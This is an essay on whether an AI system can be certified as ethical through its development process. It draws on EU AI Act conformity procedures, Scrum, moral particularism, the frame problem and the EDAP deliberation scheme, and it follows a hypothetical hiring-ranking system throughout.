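# Whether a Development Process Can Certify That an AI System Is Ethical

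## What a certificate of ethical compliance would claim

Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that something meets stated criteria. It is already used in food safety, construction and data security, and companies, regulators and researchers now want to extend it to artificial intelligence. Many of them want to certify ethical compliance, which means that an AI system meets the ethical requirements that apply to it, whether or not the law also demands them. A common proposal is to earn the certificate during development, by adding ethical reviews to a team's routine for planning, building and revising its software.

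Demand for certification comes partly from buyers, who have little evidence by which to judge AI products. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which argues for independent certification, compares the AI market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims alike. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

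Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, describe an algorithm audit as "the formal guarantee that algorithms are legal, ethical, and safe". They later define certification more modestly, as verifying that a system, method or organisation meets a set of requirements, and concede that unknown risks will remain. A system can meet a set of requirements without being ethical if the set leaves something out. Most of the dispute about ethical certificates concerns this difference between meeting requirements and being ethical.

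### Review, audit, conformity assessment and certification

In a hypothetical case, a large retailer receives tens of thousands of job applications a year and uses an AI system to rank them. Recruiters read the top fifth of the list and seldom look further down. An applicant ranked low gets a standard rejection and would like to know whether she was treated properly in the ranking.

In an ordinary review of this system, someone looks over the work and comments on it. A manager who reads the design and says it makes her uneasy has reviewed it, though she applied no fixed criteria and reached no verdict. An audit is stricter. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for this field, defines an audit as gathering relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object meets specified requirements.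 Someone has to set those requirements before the audit begins. An audit may still produce only a list of shortcomings.

Conformity assessment means demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements. It includes any tests, inspections and audits, and the maker, a customer or an independent body may carry it out. If the demonstration succeeds, a statement saying so can be issued. ISO/IEC calls this a "declaration" when the maker issues the statement, and certification only when an independent third party does. Under the standard, neither provides a contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

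The difference matters for the retailer's system. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Yet under the Commission's text of *Article 43*, which predates the article's amendment by a 2026 regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, makers of hiring systems follow a procedure called internal control, with no outside assessor. In this procedure, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the maker verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and checks its own design and development process. An applicant who hears that the system "passed its conformity assessment" might picture an independent inspector, but the procedure does not require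 one.

Certificates also differ in what they certify. A product certificate covers the properties of a particular system. A process certificate confirms that an organisation follows a stated way of working, but it doesn't directly establish anything about any one system. A certificate for a person confirms a certain competence, for instance that an auditor has passed an examination. The retailer's supplier could hold a process certificate, employ only certified engineers and still produce a poor ranking system.

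European standards have so far advanced furthest on process. A maker that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for the purpose, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for the Act's high-risk rules, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in preparation. The high-risk rules will apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

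### The four parts of a certificate

Every certificate has a criterion, some evidence, an assessor and a scope. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) give a small real example with all four in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess a facial emotion recognition system built for an art installation. In the installation, a film changes course according to the viewer's expressions.

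The criterion is the standard the object has to meet. For reliability, the team's targets included an accuracy of at least 60% on test images, and the evidence was their own testing, which gave 68.19%. Testing mattered because the original model's documented accuracy had looked acceptable, and only further tests showed that its average confidence in its own predictions was 27%. After the team rebuilt the system, average confidence rose to 78.7%, which they counted as an improvement in reliability. The improvement may be mixed, because if the 68.19% accuracy and 78.7% confidence describe the same images, the new model is overconfident on average. The team would have had to address this if the criterion had compared confidence with accuracy.

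The team that had rebuilt the system also assessed it, so in ISO/IEC's terms the result is a declaration, though the paper uses the term "self-certification". The team examined two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. They state plainly that they left out others with the same medium level of risk for lack of time, but a reader who saw only the words "satisfies the certification requirements" would not know this.

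A certificate's scope must also specify a version, a use and a period. An earlier paper by the same team, *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), notes that retraining on new data can change how an AI system behaves, which makes a new evaluation necessary. The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the system learns in use and its maker planned and documented the change at the first assessment. Periods vary widely. When an outside body certifies a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, the European Commission's text of *Article 44* allows the certificate to run for up to four years, though the body can suspend or withdraw it sooner. The worked example in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026), a proposal for certificates that carry a measured score, is due for recalibration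 after ninety days.

### How a development cycle works

A development cycle is one round of planning, building, reviewing and revising a system. Scrum is a widely used method for organising such rounds, and its inventors, Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland, define it in *The Scrum Guide* (2020). A small team, typically ten people or fewer, works from the product backlog, an ordered list of everything the product still needs. One person, the product owner, decides the order. The team picks items from the top of the list and builds them during a sprint, a fixed period of one month or less. Near the end of the sprint, it holds a sprint review, where it shows the results to people with a stake in the product and discusses with them what to do next. The team then considers how its own work went, and the next sprint starts at once.

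For the retailer's system, one sprint might produce the part that reads CVs, and the next might produce the part that scores them. Someone at a review might notice that the scoring penalises gaps in employment, which are common among people who have cared for children. The product owner would add a correction to the list, and the team might make it in the following sprint. The method appeals to people who want ethics to be part of development because objections come up while the team can still act on them easily.

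The sprint review has limited power, however. The Guide caps it at four hours for a one-month sprint, so ten such sprints allow at most forty hours to review everything, including ethics. A team may also release finished work to users before the review, and the Guide warns against treating the review as a gate to release. But the team cannot release an item that falls short of the Definition of Done, a written description of the quality that finished work must have. Such an item returns to the list.

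An ethical requirement that is meant to stop a release belongs in the Definition of Done, in words that developers can check. For example, developers can check in an afternoon whether shortlisting rates for men and women differ by less than three percentage points on the test data. Before they can check that "the ranking is fair", somebody has to decide what fairness means for this employer and these jobs.

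### Guarantees, probabilities and clean searches

Certificates with the same criterion can differ in strength. A guarantee means that the system meets the criterion in every case within the stated scope. A probability claim allows for failure or measurement error and quantifies it. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* gives an example with a compliance score of 0.808 and a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. A buyer who requires 0.75 can accept the system because the whole interval is above that threshold. A buyer who requires 0.80 should look further because the interval includes scores below 0.80. The 95% describes the uncertainty of the measurement, not the probability that the system is ethical or how often it behaves ethically.

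The weakest of these statements is that an assessor looked and found no fault. Its value depends on how thoroughly the assessor looked and what would have counted as a fault. If the ranking system mishandles one application in a hundred and an assessor checks 300 at random, the chance that all 300 were handled correctly is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore fair evidence that the fault is rarer than one in a hundred. It is no evidence about kinds of fault the assessor would not have recognised, and checking more applications of the same sort would not help.

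Experience in older fields suggests that neither of the weaker claims should be read as a guarantee. In the survey *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) concludes from the history of food safety that audits can reduce the risk of incidents but never eliminate it. Mökander adds that a box-ticking audit may create a false sense of security, which raises the risk.

### Three certificates for one hiring system

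Suppose the retailer's careers page displays a certificate that reads "This system is ethical". The rejected applicant would take this literally, as a guarantee that the system had not wronged her in any way, whether through bias against her age, a penalty for her years of caring for a parent, use of data she never agreed to share, or a rejection that nobody can explain. But the certificate gives no criteria for "ethical" and doesn't specify which version of the system, which use or what period it covers. She could not work out what evidence would count against it, so she could hardly challenge it. She would learn little more than that some assessor approved of the system.

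The second certificate reads "This system was developed under an ethics procedure". An outsider can check this claim against meeting minutes and records of changes. The applicant would learn that people whose job was to raise ethical concerns had opportunities to do so, but not whether anyone raised the concern that affects her, whether the team acted on it, or how the finished system ranks people like her. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make the same criticism of existing schemes. They compared ten instruments of AI governance, from laws to consumer labels, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The ten do well on process and risk management, which most of them were designed to address.

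The third certificate is narrower and more informative: "Selection rates for women and men differed by less than three percentage points, for version 2.1, on 10,000 applications from last year". A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who reach the shortlist. If the system shortlisted 760 of 4,000 women and 1,240 of 6,000 men, the rates are 19% and 20.7%, and the claim holds. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, and the applicant learns that the system did not favour men over women by a wide margin on those applications.

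She does not learn whether the system judged her own application well. Other groups may have fared much worse. If 500 of the women were over fifty and the system shortlisted 40 of them, their selection rate would be 8%, and the certificate would still be true. This year's applicants may also differ from last year's. A small gap in selection rates does not settle whether the system is fair, because fairness has several competing measures and, as Akula and Garibay note, no algorithm can satisfy all of them at once. Somebody made ethical choices in picking this measure and the three-point limit, and the certificate does not include the reasons for them.

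So the more precisely an assessor can justify a certificate's claim, the less of the applicant's question that claim answers. Whether this trade-off is unavoidable depends on whether a development process with a finite number of review cycles can justify certifying that the resulting AI system meets all the ethical requirements that apply to it, and if not, on what the process can justify certifying.

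Some argue that a development process cannot justify the full claim, because an ethical judgement weighs everything relevant together and the weighing has no fixed end. Others reply that a team can reach a reasonable stopping point if it deliberates well as it builds. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues for placing that deliberation inside Scrum-style teams instead of relying on codes of conduct. More cautious people would certify only limited claims, such as the one about selection rates. Some would rely on corporate governance, the arrangements by which a company is directed, supervised and held to its stated aims, and others on outside auditors, who can report their findings whether or not anyone issues a certificate.

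## The case that ethical review has no fixed end

The case against a full ethical certificate rests on general features of moral judgement, and most of it predates the AI systems that companies now want to certify. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and town planners each contributed a part, usually while writing about other subjects. No single text appears to combine these parts into an argument about development cycles, so the version below is a reconstruction, in the strongest form its sources support.

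1. Whether a fact counts for or against an action, and how heavily, depends on the other facts present.
2. Any fact might turn out to matter, and nobody can list in advance all those that will.
3. So any ethical verdict on an AI system may meet a defeater, a further consideration that would overturn it.
4. So no number of development cycles guarantees that the finished system meets all the ethical requirements that apply to it.

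### Holism about reasons

The argument opens with holism about reasons. Jonathan Dancy, its leading defender, argued for it in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and gives a shorter account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. In one of his examples, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have swallowed a drug that swaps red and blue in your vision, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no longer any reason to believe it is red. Reasons for action vary in the same way. That an act is illegal usually counts against it, yet a protester may break an intrusive law precisely because it is the law. Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons are more regular.

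The relevance of a five-year gap in an applicant's employment could vary like this in the retailer's hiring system. If the job needs recent experience, the gap is some reason to rank her lower. If the retailer trains every recruit from the beginning, it may be no reason to do so. If she spent the five years caring for a parent and the job is selling mobility aids, the gap may count in her favour. A fixed penalty for gaps would suit only the job that needs recent experience.

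Writers on holism use "defeater" for a fact that cancels a reason, and "enabler" for a background condition that must hold for a reason to count. The argument about certificates depends on a broader kind of defeater, a fact that overturns a whole verdict, though such a fact could do so by cancelling a single reason on which the verdict depended.

Dancy's opponents are generalists, who think that moral judgement depends on principles. They can respond to counterexamples by writing exceptions into the principle. For example, the principle that a promise is a reason to do what one promised fails if the promised act is immoral, so the generalist adds that exception. It also fails if the promise was made under duress, so the generalist adds another. Dancy writes that this exchange "has no obvious stopping point", though the critic may eventually run out of counterexamples.

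A team that keeps its ethical requirements in a Definition of Done could face the same problem. It might write that the ranking must not penalise gaps in employment, then make an exception for jobs that need recent experience, then narrow the exception because the retailer will train some of those recruits anyway. When the team runs out of qualifications to add, there may still be others that its members haven't thought of.

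A better generalist answer accepts holism but denies that it rules out principles. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever defend this answer and describe it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). On their view, a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters act on them in regular ways. They read Kant as an example, since he holds that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme moral principle, and otherwise counts for nothing. One principle therefore governs how the force of the same fact varies. Dancy replies that if holism is true, such principles would be "cosmic accidents".

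The generalists are right on the point of logic. A bishop's value in chess depends on every other piece on the board, yet the rules of chess fit on a page. Dependence on context is compatible with a finite pattern, so it cannot by itself show that ethical review has no end.

A particularist can go further and claim that no finite formula captures how reasons combine into a verdict. Selim Berker argues that this claim undermines the idea of a reason. To call something a reason is to say that it counts in favour of an act, and Berker doubts that "counting in favour" means anything definite if no such formula connects reasons to the verdict. His argument has critics, but reviewers still face a practical difficulty. Someone who lists reasons for and against a release, but believes that no finite account could link such a list to a decision, will have trouble explaining what the list is for.

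### Twenty considerations

A rough calculation shows how much review holism alone would require. Suppose the retailer's team lists 20 considerations that might affect whether its system treats an applicant properly, such as her age, her years of caring and whether she agreed to share her data. If considerations interacted only two at a time, the team would have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to examine. Spending a minute on each would take three hours and ten minutes, which would just fit into a four-hour sprint review.

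Under holism, larger groups of considerations can also interact, since the effect of one fact on another may depend on a third. Each consideration is either present or absent, so 20 considerations have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need nearly nine years of full-time work. That is far too long for a sprint, but the task is finite. Most of it is also unnecessary, because 50,000 applications can present at most 50,000 different combinations, fewer than one in twenty of the total.

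Suppose somebody finds a twenty-first consideration, which is that the system misreads CVs by people writing in a second language. The number of combinations doubles to 2,097,152, because every combination the team had already judged has a counterpart that includes the new fact. The team could score the new fact once and add it to the old totals if reasons had fixed weights, but under holism the new fact may change how the old ones count.

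Holism therefore increases the work that each new consideration requires. But the review has no fixed end because reviewers may keep finding new considerations. Even if every reason had a fixed weight, an unlisted one could be heavy enough to change the verdict, so the case against certificates depends less on Dancy's holism than on the possibility of missing considerations.

Even a finite list of considerations would rule out a guarantee if nobody could tell when it was complete. Suppose that exactly 21 considerations matter. A team that has listed 20 still has work to do and a team that has listed all 21 has finished, but neither can tell from its list which position it is in. This argument doesn't depend on the halting problem, a theorem about whether computer programs finish running. It also limits how much the generalist answer can help a certifier, because someone would have to write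 out the finite set of principles and show that nothing is missing. Ridge and McKeever credit a person of full practical wisdom with at least an implicit grasp of the principles, but an assessor cannot check a system against principles that nobody has put into words.

### Can anyone close the list?

The best-known argument that nobody can complete such a list began as a technical problem in AI, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Murray Shanahan explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* with two actions, painting an object and moving it. A program with one logical formula for each action can derive that a moved object has a new position, but not that it has kept its colour. Someone has to add a formula for the fact that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and a similar one for almost every other pairing of an action with a property.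 With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that means close to 100,000 extra formulas. Researchers have largely solved this version by having the program assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw a wider problem behind it. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved and the teapot has not, but any spoon resting in the cup has moved too. How could the robot establish that it has revised every belief that needed revising? Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The robot could consider only what is relevant, but relevance depends on the task. That the cup can now be filled matters for making tea, while the bare shelf under it matters more for cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, added that recognising a context requires judging what is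 relevant in some broader context, which raises the same difficulty again. Fodor concluded that anything could be relevant, as it could in testing a scientific theory.

Fodor was writing about belief, but Horgan and Timmons (2009) apply the frame problem to ethics in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* They argue that no set of exceptionless general principles fully captures morality, which would leave a certifier without a complete standard to check against. But they also argue that people can master morality without such a set. If they are right, a reviewer may judge a system well without a complete set of principles, and the frame problem is no reason to distrust ethical judgement as such.

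The claim that anything could be relevant might also mean either that every fact matters in some possible situation or that any fact might matter in the situation at hand. Holism doesn't support the second, stronger reading. As Ridge and McKeever state it, a fact that is a reason in one case could have a different effect in another, even if it has the same effect in every case that ever arises. A reviewer of the retailer's system has no duty to investigate facts like the phases of the moon. But she does have to allow for the likelihood that some fact relevant to this system is missing from everyone's list, which experience supports more than philosophy does.

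In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson (2022) cite an example from the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, Kerr told her three young sons to stay out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and keep their bicycles off the front steps. The boys ate the daisies on the dining table. Kerr could have added daisies to the list for the next party, but she had no way to show that the list was then complete. Seo and Thorson add that each rule requires further rules about how and when to apply it, so a longer list also leaves more to interpret.

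Some lists of relevant facts can be completed, though. Shanahan notes that the successes of classical AI came in narrow domains such as chess, where designers know the relevant facts in advance. The retailer's narrow claim about selection rates is similar. Whoever wrote it decided which facts count, so a reviewer can finish checking it. Nobody can limit the claim that the system is ethical in this way, because any fact left out might make the claim false.

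### Defaults, prohibitions and exclusions

Even with an open list, a reviewer may be entitled to stop somewhere. Dancy allows that some considerations are reasons by default. Pain, for example, is bad unless something explains why it is not in a particular case. A reviewer who learns that the system's rejection letters cause distress can count this against it at once, without first ruling out every unusual circumstance in which it might not matter. The solution to the narrow frame problem similarly uses an assumption that stands until contrary evidence arrives. Defaults let a reviewer reach a judgement under an open list, but that judgement is not final, because further facts may always displace a default.

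Richard Holton suggests that a sound moral principle contains a hidden clause, "that's it." For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. The clause means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. A certificate that an AI system is ethical would need the same clause. It would have to state that the system passed its checks, and that's it, so the system is ethical. A team can use its records to prove that the system passed its checks, but not that no further principle applies.

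If some acts are wrong whatever else is true, a review can fail a system for committing one, and the team can stop there because no later fact will change the verdict. Ravi Thakral, who compares moral principles to loose generalisations such as "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", still allows that a ban on torturing babies for fun may have no exceptions. But absolute prohibitions can't make a passing verdict final, because a system that breaks none of them may still treat people badly in ways they don't cover.

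Dancy also objects that absolute principles leave no room for real moral conflict. If one principle makes an act wrong and another makes it right, one of them must be false. A list containing only prohibitions could avoid this objection, provided the company can always satisfy every item by not using the system.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described another way to cut deliberation short, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Equality law arguably gives the retailer one. If its customers prefer young shop assistants, the team should leave that preference out of the ranking rather than give it a small weight. Promises and professional rules can work similarly, and each may remove a whole class of facts from the review. This is probably the most useful of the replies for a certifier, because an institution can decide and publish what is out of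 bounds. But exclusions have limits. A rule against considering age has to give way where the law reserves a job for adults, and a holist will doubt that anyone can list all such cases in advance. Removing some reasons also does not show that the team has found all the others.

### Problems without a stopping rule

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) reached a similar conclusion from the practice of public planning. They called its problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones such as a chess puzzle, where a player can tell when she has the answer. A wicked problem has no stopping rule. Planners learn what the problem is by working on a solution, and each proposal raises questions that nobody could have asked before. They stop with a plan that seems good enough, for reasons outside the problem such as a lack of time or money, just as a sprint review stops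 when its four hours run out.

Rittel and Webber had another argument that such problems never end, which does not depend on holism or open lists. A plan's consequences continue for years, so no test of it is final. For example, applicants might learn to write their CVs for the retailer's system, and those who could afford coaching might gain an advantage. Reviewers could not observe this before the system's release.

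The comparison with town planning is weaker before a system is released. A planner cannot build a motorway to see whether it is a good idea, which Rittel and Webber counted among the marks of a wicked problem. A software team, however, can try several rankings on last year's applications without rejecting anybody. This gives some support to people who want to deal with ethics during development. After release the comparison holds, since correcting the system may do nothing for the applicants an earlier version rejected.

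John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium has no natural last step either. A person compares her judgements about cases with the principles she accepts, and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit. She must then consider rival theories and the philosophical arguments for and against them, as the Encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. Rawls treated some judgements as "fixed points", but according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, even these remain open to revision. Rawls doubted that anyone ever fully reaches the equilibrium.

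Philosophers also disagree about what should go into the comparison. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a dispute over whether to include only judgements that a person holds with confidence. Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgement out of hand. If a manager feels uneasy about the retailer's design but is not sure that anything is wrong, that unease would count on Raz's view but might be excluded on a stricter one.

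However, Rawls meant the method for justifying a conception of justice, not for deciding single cases. A team can release software without completing a theory of justice, just as a judge can pass sentence without completing one. The method still bears on certificates, though less directly, because if the principles behind a certificate's criterion remain open to revision, a system can meet today's criterion and fall short of a better one.

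Vague criteria would cause difficulty even if the team knew every relevant fact. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, approach this difficulty through an ancient puzzle: if you remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, when does it stop being a heap? An epistemicist answers that there is a sharp boundary but we don't know where it is. An ontic incomparabilist answers that nothing in the world makes one boundary correct. A semantic indeterminist answers that the boundary lies wherever a community of speakers agrees to put it.

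These answers have different consequences for the retailer's limit of three percentage points. If there is a true gap at which a ranking becomes unfair, more research might find it. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with attempts to have machines learn human preferences from behaviour. If no boundary is correct, research will not find one, and people who object to the system may refuse it altogether. If agreement sets the boundary, the retailer, its applicants and a regulator could settle on a figure. Dobbe and colleagues find each answer incomplete and argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what "safe" means. They want developers to deliberate with the people affected, and regard this deliberation as itself a goal of AI safety.

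Yet they also hope for feedback channels through which safety issues "can be exhaustively addressed". This is in tension with their observation that formal set-ups "can never formalize everything". The hope is reasonable if it means that every issue someone raises gets an answer, but too strong if it means that no issue remains.

Vagueness can also be a reason to stop. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, though the choice between them may matter a good deal. Suppose one version of the retailer's system explains its rankings more clearly and another ranks men and women slightly more evenly. If the two are on a par, further review will not find the better version, so somebody has to choose and take responsibility for the choice.

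### What follows from a possible defeater

If any verdict on the system may meet a defeater, the team cannot be certain of its verdict, so it cannot honestly issue a guarantee in the strict sense. This matters because some people do promise one. Akula and Garibay, for example, describe an algorithm audit as a "formal guarantee." But it is easy to read too much into the argument.

The verdict may be correct. If the system meets every requirement, no consideration would overturn the verdict once everything was known, and saying that one "may" reflects only the limits of the team's knowledge. Further facts can also make a team doubt a correct verdict for a while. For example, the system shortlisted 40 of the 500 women over fifty, or 8%, against 19% of all women. A reviewer who found this figure would be right to reopen the case. But suppose she then learned that 300 of the 500 had applied for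 vacancies that the retailer withdrew before anyone drew up a shortlist. The rate among the rest would be 40 out of 200, or 20%, and her worry would largely disappear.

Confidence can also grow without becoming certainty. If each review cycle halved the chance that a serious defeater remained, ten cycles would cut that chance to less than a thousandth of its starting value, but never to zero. Whether real reviews come close to this rate is a statistical question that holism does not settle.

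Unless a system breaks an absolute prohibition, a team that judges it unethical may also have missed something that would change the verdict. The lack of a fixed end to ethical review is therefore not a reason to leave the system switched off, though a separate argument about who should bear the risk of error might provide one.

In the debate over particularism, Alan Thomas has criticised the assumption that a person knows something only if she can rule out every possible defeater. Hardly anyone could meet that standard even for knowing that the milk in the fridge was about to go off. By a more ordinary standard, a team could know that its system treats applicants acceptably without being able to guarantee it. Some particularists, however, regard moral wisdom as a skill that applies widely but can fail in utterly novel circumstances. A team that has reviewed many ordinary products may meet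 such circumstances in its first AI system.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Ethics boards, auditors and courts also weigh many considerations, and a judge can no more list everything that might matter than a software team can. If an incomplete list discredits the team's verdict, it should discredit theirs too, and few people would accept that no court is ever justified in a judgement. This objection refutes the claim that ethical review is pointless, but it does not show that review can guarantee a system is ethical, because courts do not guarantee that they are right. A court ends a case by authority, under rules about evidence and appeal, and can sometimes reopen it when new evidence appears. An ethical certificate could work the same way if it recorded a decision that a named assessor reached on stated evidence.

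Outside auditors and company boards may be more independent or more experienced than a development team, but they face the same open-ended list of ethical questions, so they cannot guarantee that a system is ethical either.

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor’s Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, press a similar objection against Fodor. They imagine a host choosing a main course for Granny, who likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in osso bucco. The host buys veal shanks, forgetting that Granny once said you can't find good veal any more. The host has overlooked relevant evidence, as everyone who makes a decision does. If rationality required considering all the evidence, nobody would be rational, and Sperber and Wilson doubt that anyone would want to be, because a rational person could form so few beliefs. The dissertation *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge,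 and Practical Reason* makes the same objection more formally. It argues that Fodor relies on a norm of rationality that nobody can satisfy, and that we should replace it with one that people can satisfy at least in principle.

Sperber and Wilson propose that a thinker weigh the benefit of further information against the effort of processing it. Several lines of thought compete for her attention, and she drops one when another seems more promising. This lets her stop without a complete list, as does satisficing, which means accepting the first option that meets a set standard. They concede that this approach would end some inquiries too early, including some with great hidden potential. In Shanahan's summary, Fodor replies that human limits explain why people limit the evidence they consider, but not where they ought to set the limit.

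That rejoinder has extra force in ethical review, because one party bears the expense of further review and another benefits from it. The host who thinks too little has to face Granny himself. The retailer pays for another review cycle, but if it skips that cycle, the rejected applicant is harmed by any problem the cycle would have found. A team that stops when more review no longer seems worth the effort can defend its decision to her only if it counted her loss in full.

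## The case that ethics can be built into development

The researchers who have made the fullest case for building ethics into development accept that ethical deliberation could go on for ever, but they argue that a team can still deliberate well, reach a decision it can defend and continue its work. Most of them belonged to a project at bidt, a research institute in Munich, where computer scientists, philosophers and a behavioural economist worked together until the end of 2025. They named their scheme Ethical Deliberation for Agile Processes (EDAP). In agile methods, of which Scrum is the most common, a team plans only a few weeks ahead and revises its plans as the product develops.

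### Why codes of conduct leave decisions open

Professional bodies, companies and governments have published more than a hundred codes of conduct for software developers. The codes largely agree on the main values. *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, by Jan Gogoll and colleagues, cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, 73 of which mention transparency. But these values conflict when a developer tries to apply them.

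Gogoll and colleagues explain the conflict with a graph that scores every possible design for privacy and for transparency. Some designs do badly on both, and a team can improve them without giving anything up. In others, which economists call Pareto optimal, more of one value means less of the other. A code that lists both values can rule out the first kind, but it can't help the team choose among the Pareto-optimal designs. The right choice also depends on the use. We might accept constant location tracking of professional athletes to catch doping, yet be appalled by it in a navigation app. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, concedes that its own code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

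Gogoll and colleagues expect that, without guidance, some developers will pick whichever value is easiest to satisfy. They expect others to become indifferent, go by gut feeling, or wait until the product is finished and then look for values that fit it. In the retailer's team, a developer who wants to keep the penalty for gaps in employment could appeal to accuracy, while a colleague who wants to remove it could appeal to fairness under the same ethics code.

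This shows that a code cannot replace judgement, but codes may still be useful. The EDAP group itself uses them as a source of values to start from. Whether codes change what developers decide is a separate question that needs experiments.

Gogoll and colleagues also limit the judgement they ask of developers. Their main example is a robot that looks after elderly people. Society decides whether such robots are acceptable, a company decides whether to make one, and a project team decides what it should be able to do. Developers decide how to build it. They might, for instance, have it blur its camera images or never store them. A developer who thinks somebody higher up has missed a serious problem has a duty to raise it, but she does not settle it herself.

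On this view, the retailer's developers could decide how the ranking treats gaps in employment, but not whether a machine should rank job applicants at all. An applicant might object to any such ranking, however well built. The developers would not have deliberated about her objection, so a certificate based on their deliberation could not cover it.

### Why agile teams might do this well

Even within those limits, developers have many decisions to make. Gogoll and colleagues imagine a client who asks an agile team to keep birds off a property. A member who has worked in construction suggests spikes, a former falconer suggests a falcon, a sound engineer suggests high-pitched noise, and an environmental activist suggests catching the birds and releasing them elsewhere. All four methods are compatible with the client's request, but they would affect the birds differently.

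The EDAP group gives five reasons for thinking that agile teams are well suited to such choices. The first is that most software companies already use agile methods, at least loosely, so they would not have to change how they work completely. A company could add an ethical discussion to an existing fortnightly meeting and see whether it helped.

Agile teams also have flat hierarchies. Developers often see problems their managers cannot, and have more reason to look for problems if they are free to act on them. The group cites a laboratory experiment in which workers who preferred an ethical workplace performed better when they were responsible for it than when somebody imposed it on them. This is some evidence that responsibility motivates people, but better performance at work doesn't show that they make better ethical decisions.

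Members of an agile team also know a good deal about each other's work, which can help them catch ethical problems that arise where two parts of a system meet. The developer who extracts dates from CVs may not know that a colleague's scoring program treats a missing year as a sign of unreliability. If the two talk every day, one of them may notice the problem.

Each sprint also ends with working software, so the team can discuss an actual ranking instead of fairness in general. This is probably the group's best reason. If people come to understand a wicked problem only by working on a solution, as Rittel and Webber thought, it makes sense to deliberate while building it.

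The group's last reason is that a sprint gives deliberation an obvious end. A planning meeting for a two-week sprint lasts about four hours, by which time the team must either reach a decision or deliberately carry the question into the next sprint. Without such a limit, the group fears, conscientious developers will keep searching for the perfect design and never feel that they have done enough. Pretschner, Zuber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethik in der agilen Software-Entwicklung*, add that people can only decide a true dilemma, not resolve it, so a team gains nothing by prolonging the discussion.

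They also admit that agile methods do not suit every project, and they list regulated development processes and certification among the known obstacles. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to earn an ethical certificate this way, because an assessor depends on documentation, which agile developers value less than working software. The retailer's supplier would have to write down much more than many agile teams are used to.

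### The hiring system under EDAP

*Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse* (Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues, 2020) divides EDAP into eight phases, each with questions for the team. Pretschner's lecture slides, *Software Can Do Wrong* (2023), reduce these to five activities. The slides list the activities only as headings, but the 2020 questions make it fairly clear what each would involve for the retailer's system.

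The team begins with a descriptive analysis. It writes a description of the system, including its purpose and who influences it, and lists the people it affects and the available technical approaches. The retailer's team should note that recruiters rarely read beyond the top fifth of the list, so a low rank nearly always means rejection. It should also list its two technical options, which are to train the system on past hiring decisions or to score CVs against criteria for each job.

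The next step is the value analysis, for which Pretschner names six kinds of value: those of the company, the profession, digital technology in general, the data, the field of use and the particular context. The retailer may have promised publicly to welcome people back after a career break, which would be a company value. Privacy matters for almost any digital technology, and equal treatment matters throughout employment. The team collects these values and records who holds each one, but does not yet judge between them.

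In the third activity, the team turns values into requirements and requirements into mechanisms. The promise to people returning to work could become a requirement that a gap in employment not lower an applicant's rank unless the job needs recent experience. As a mechanism, the team might hide the gap from the scoring program and let recruiters mark the jobs that are exceptions.

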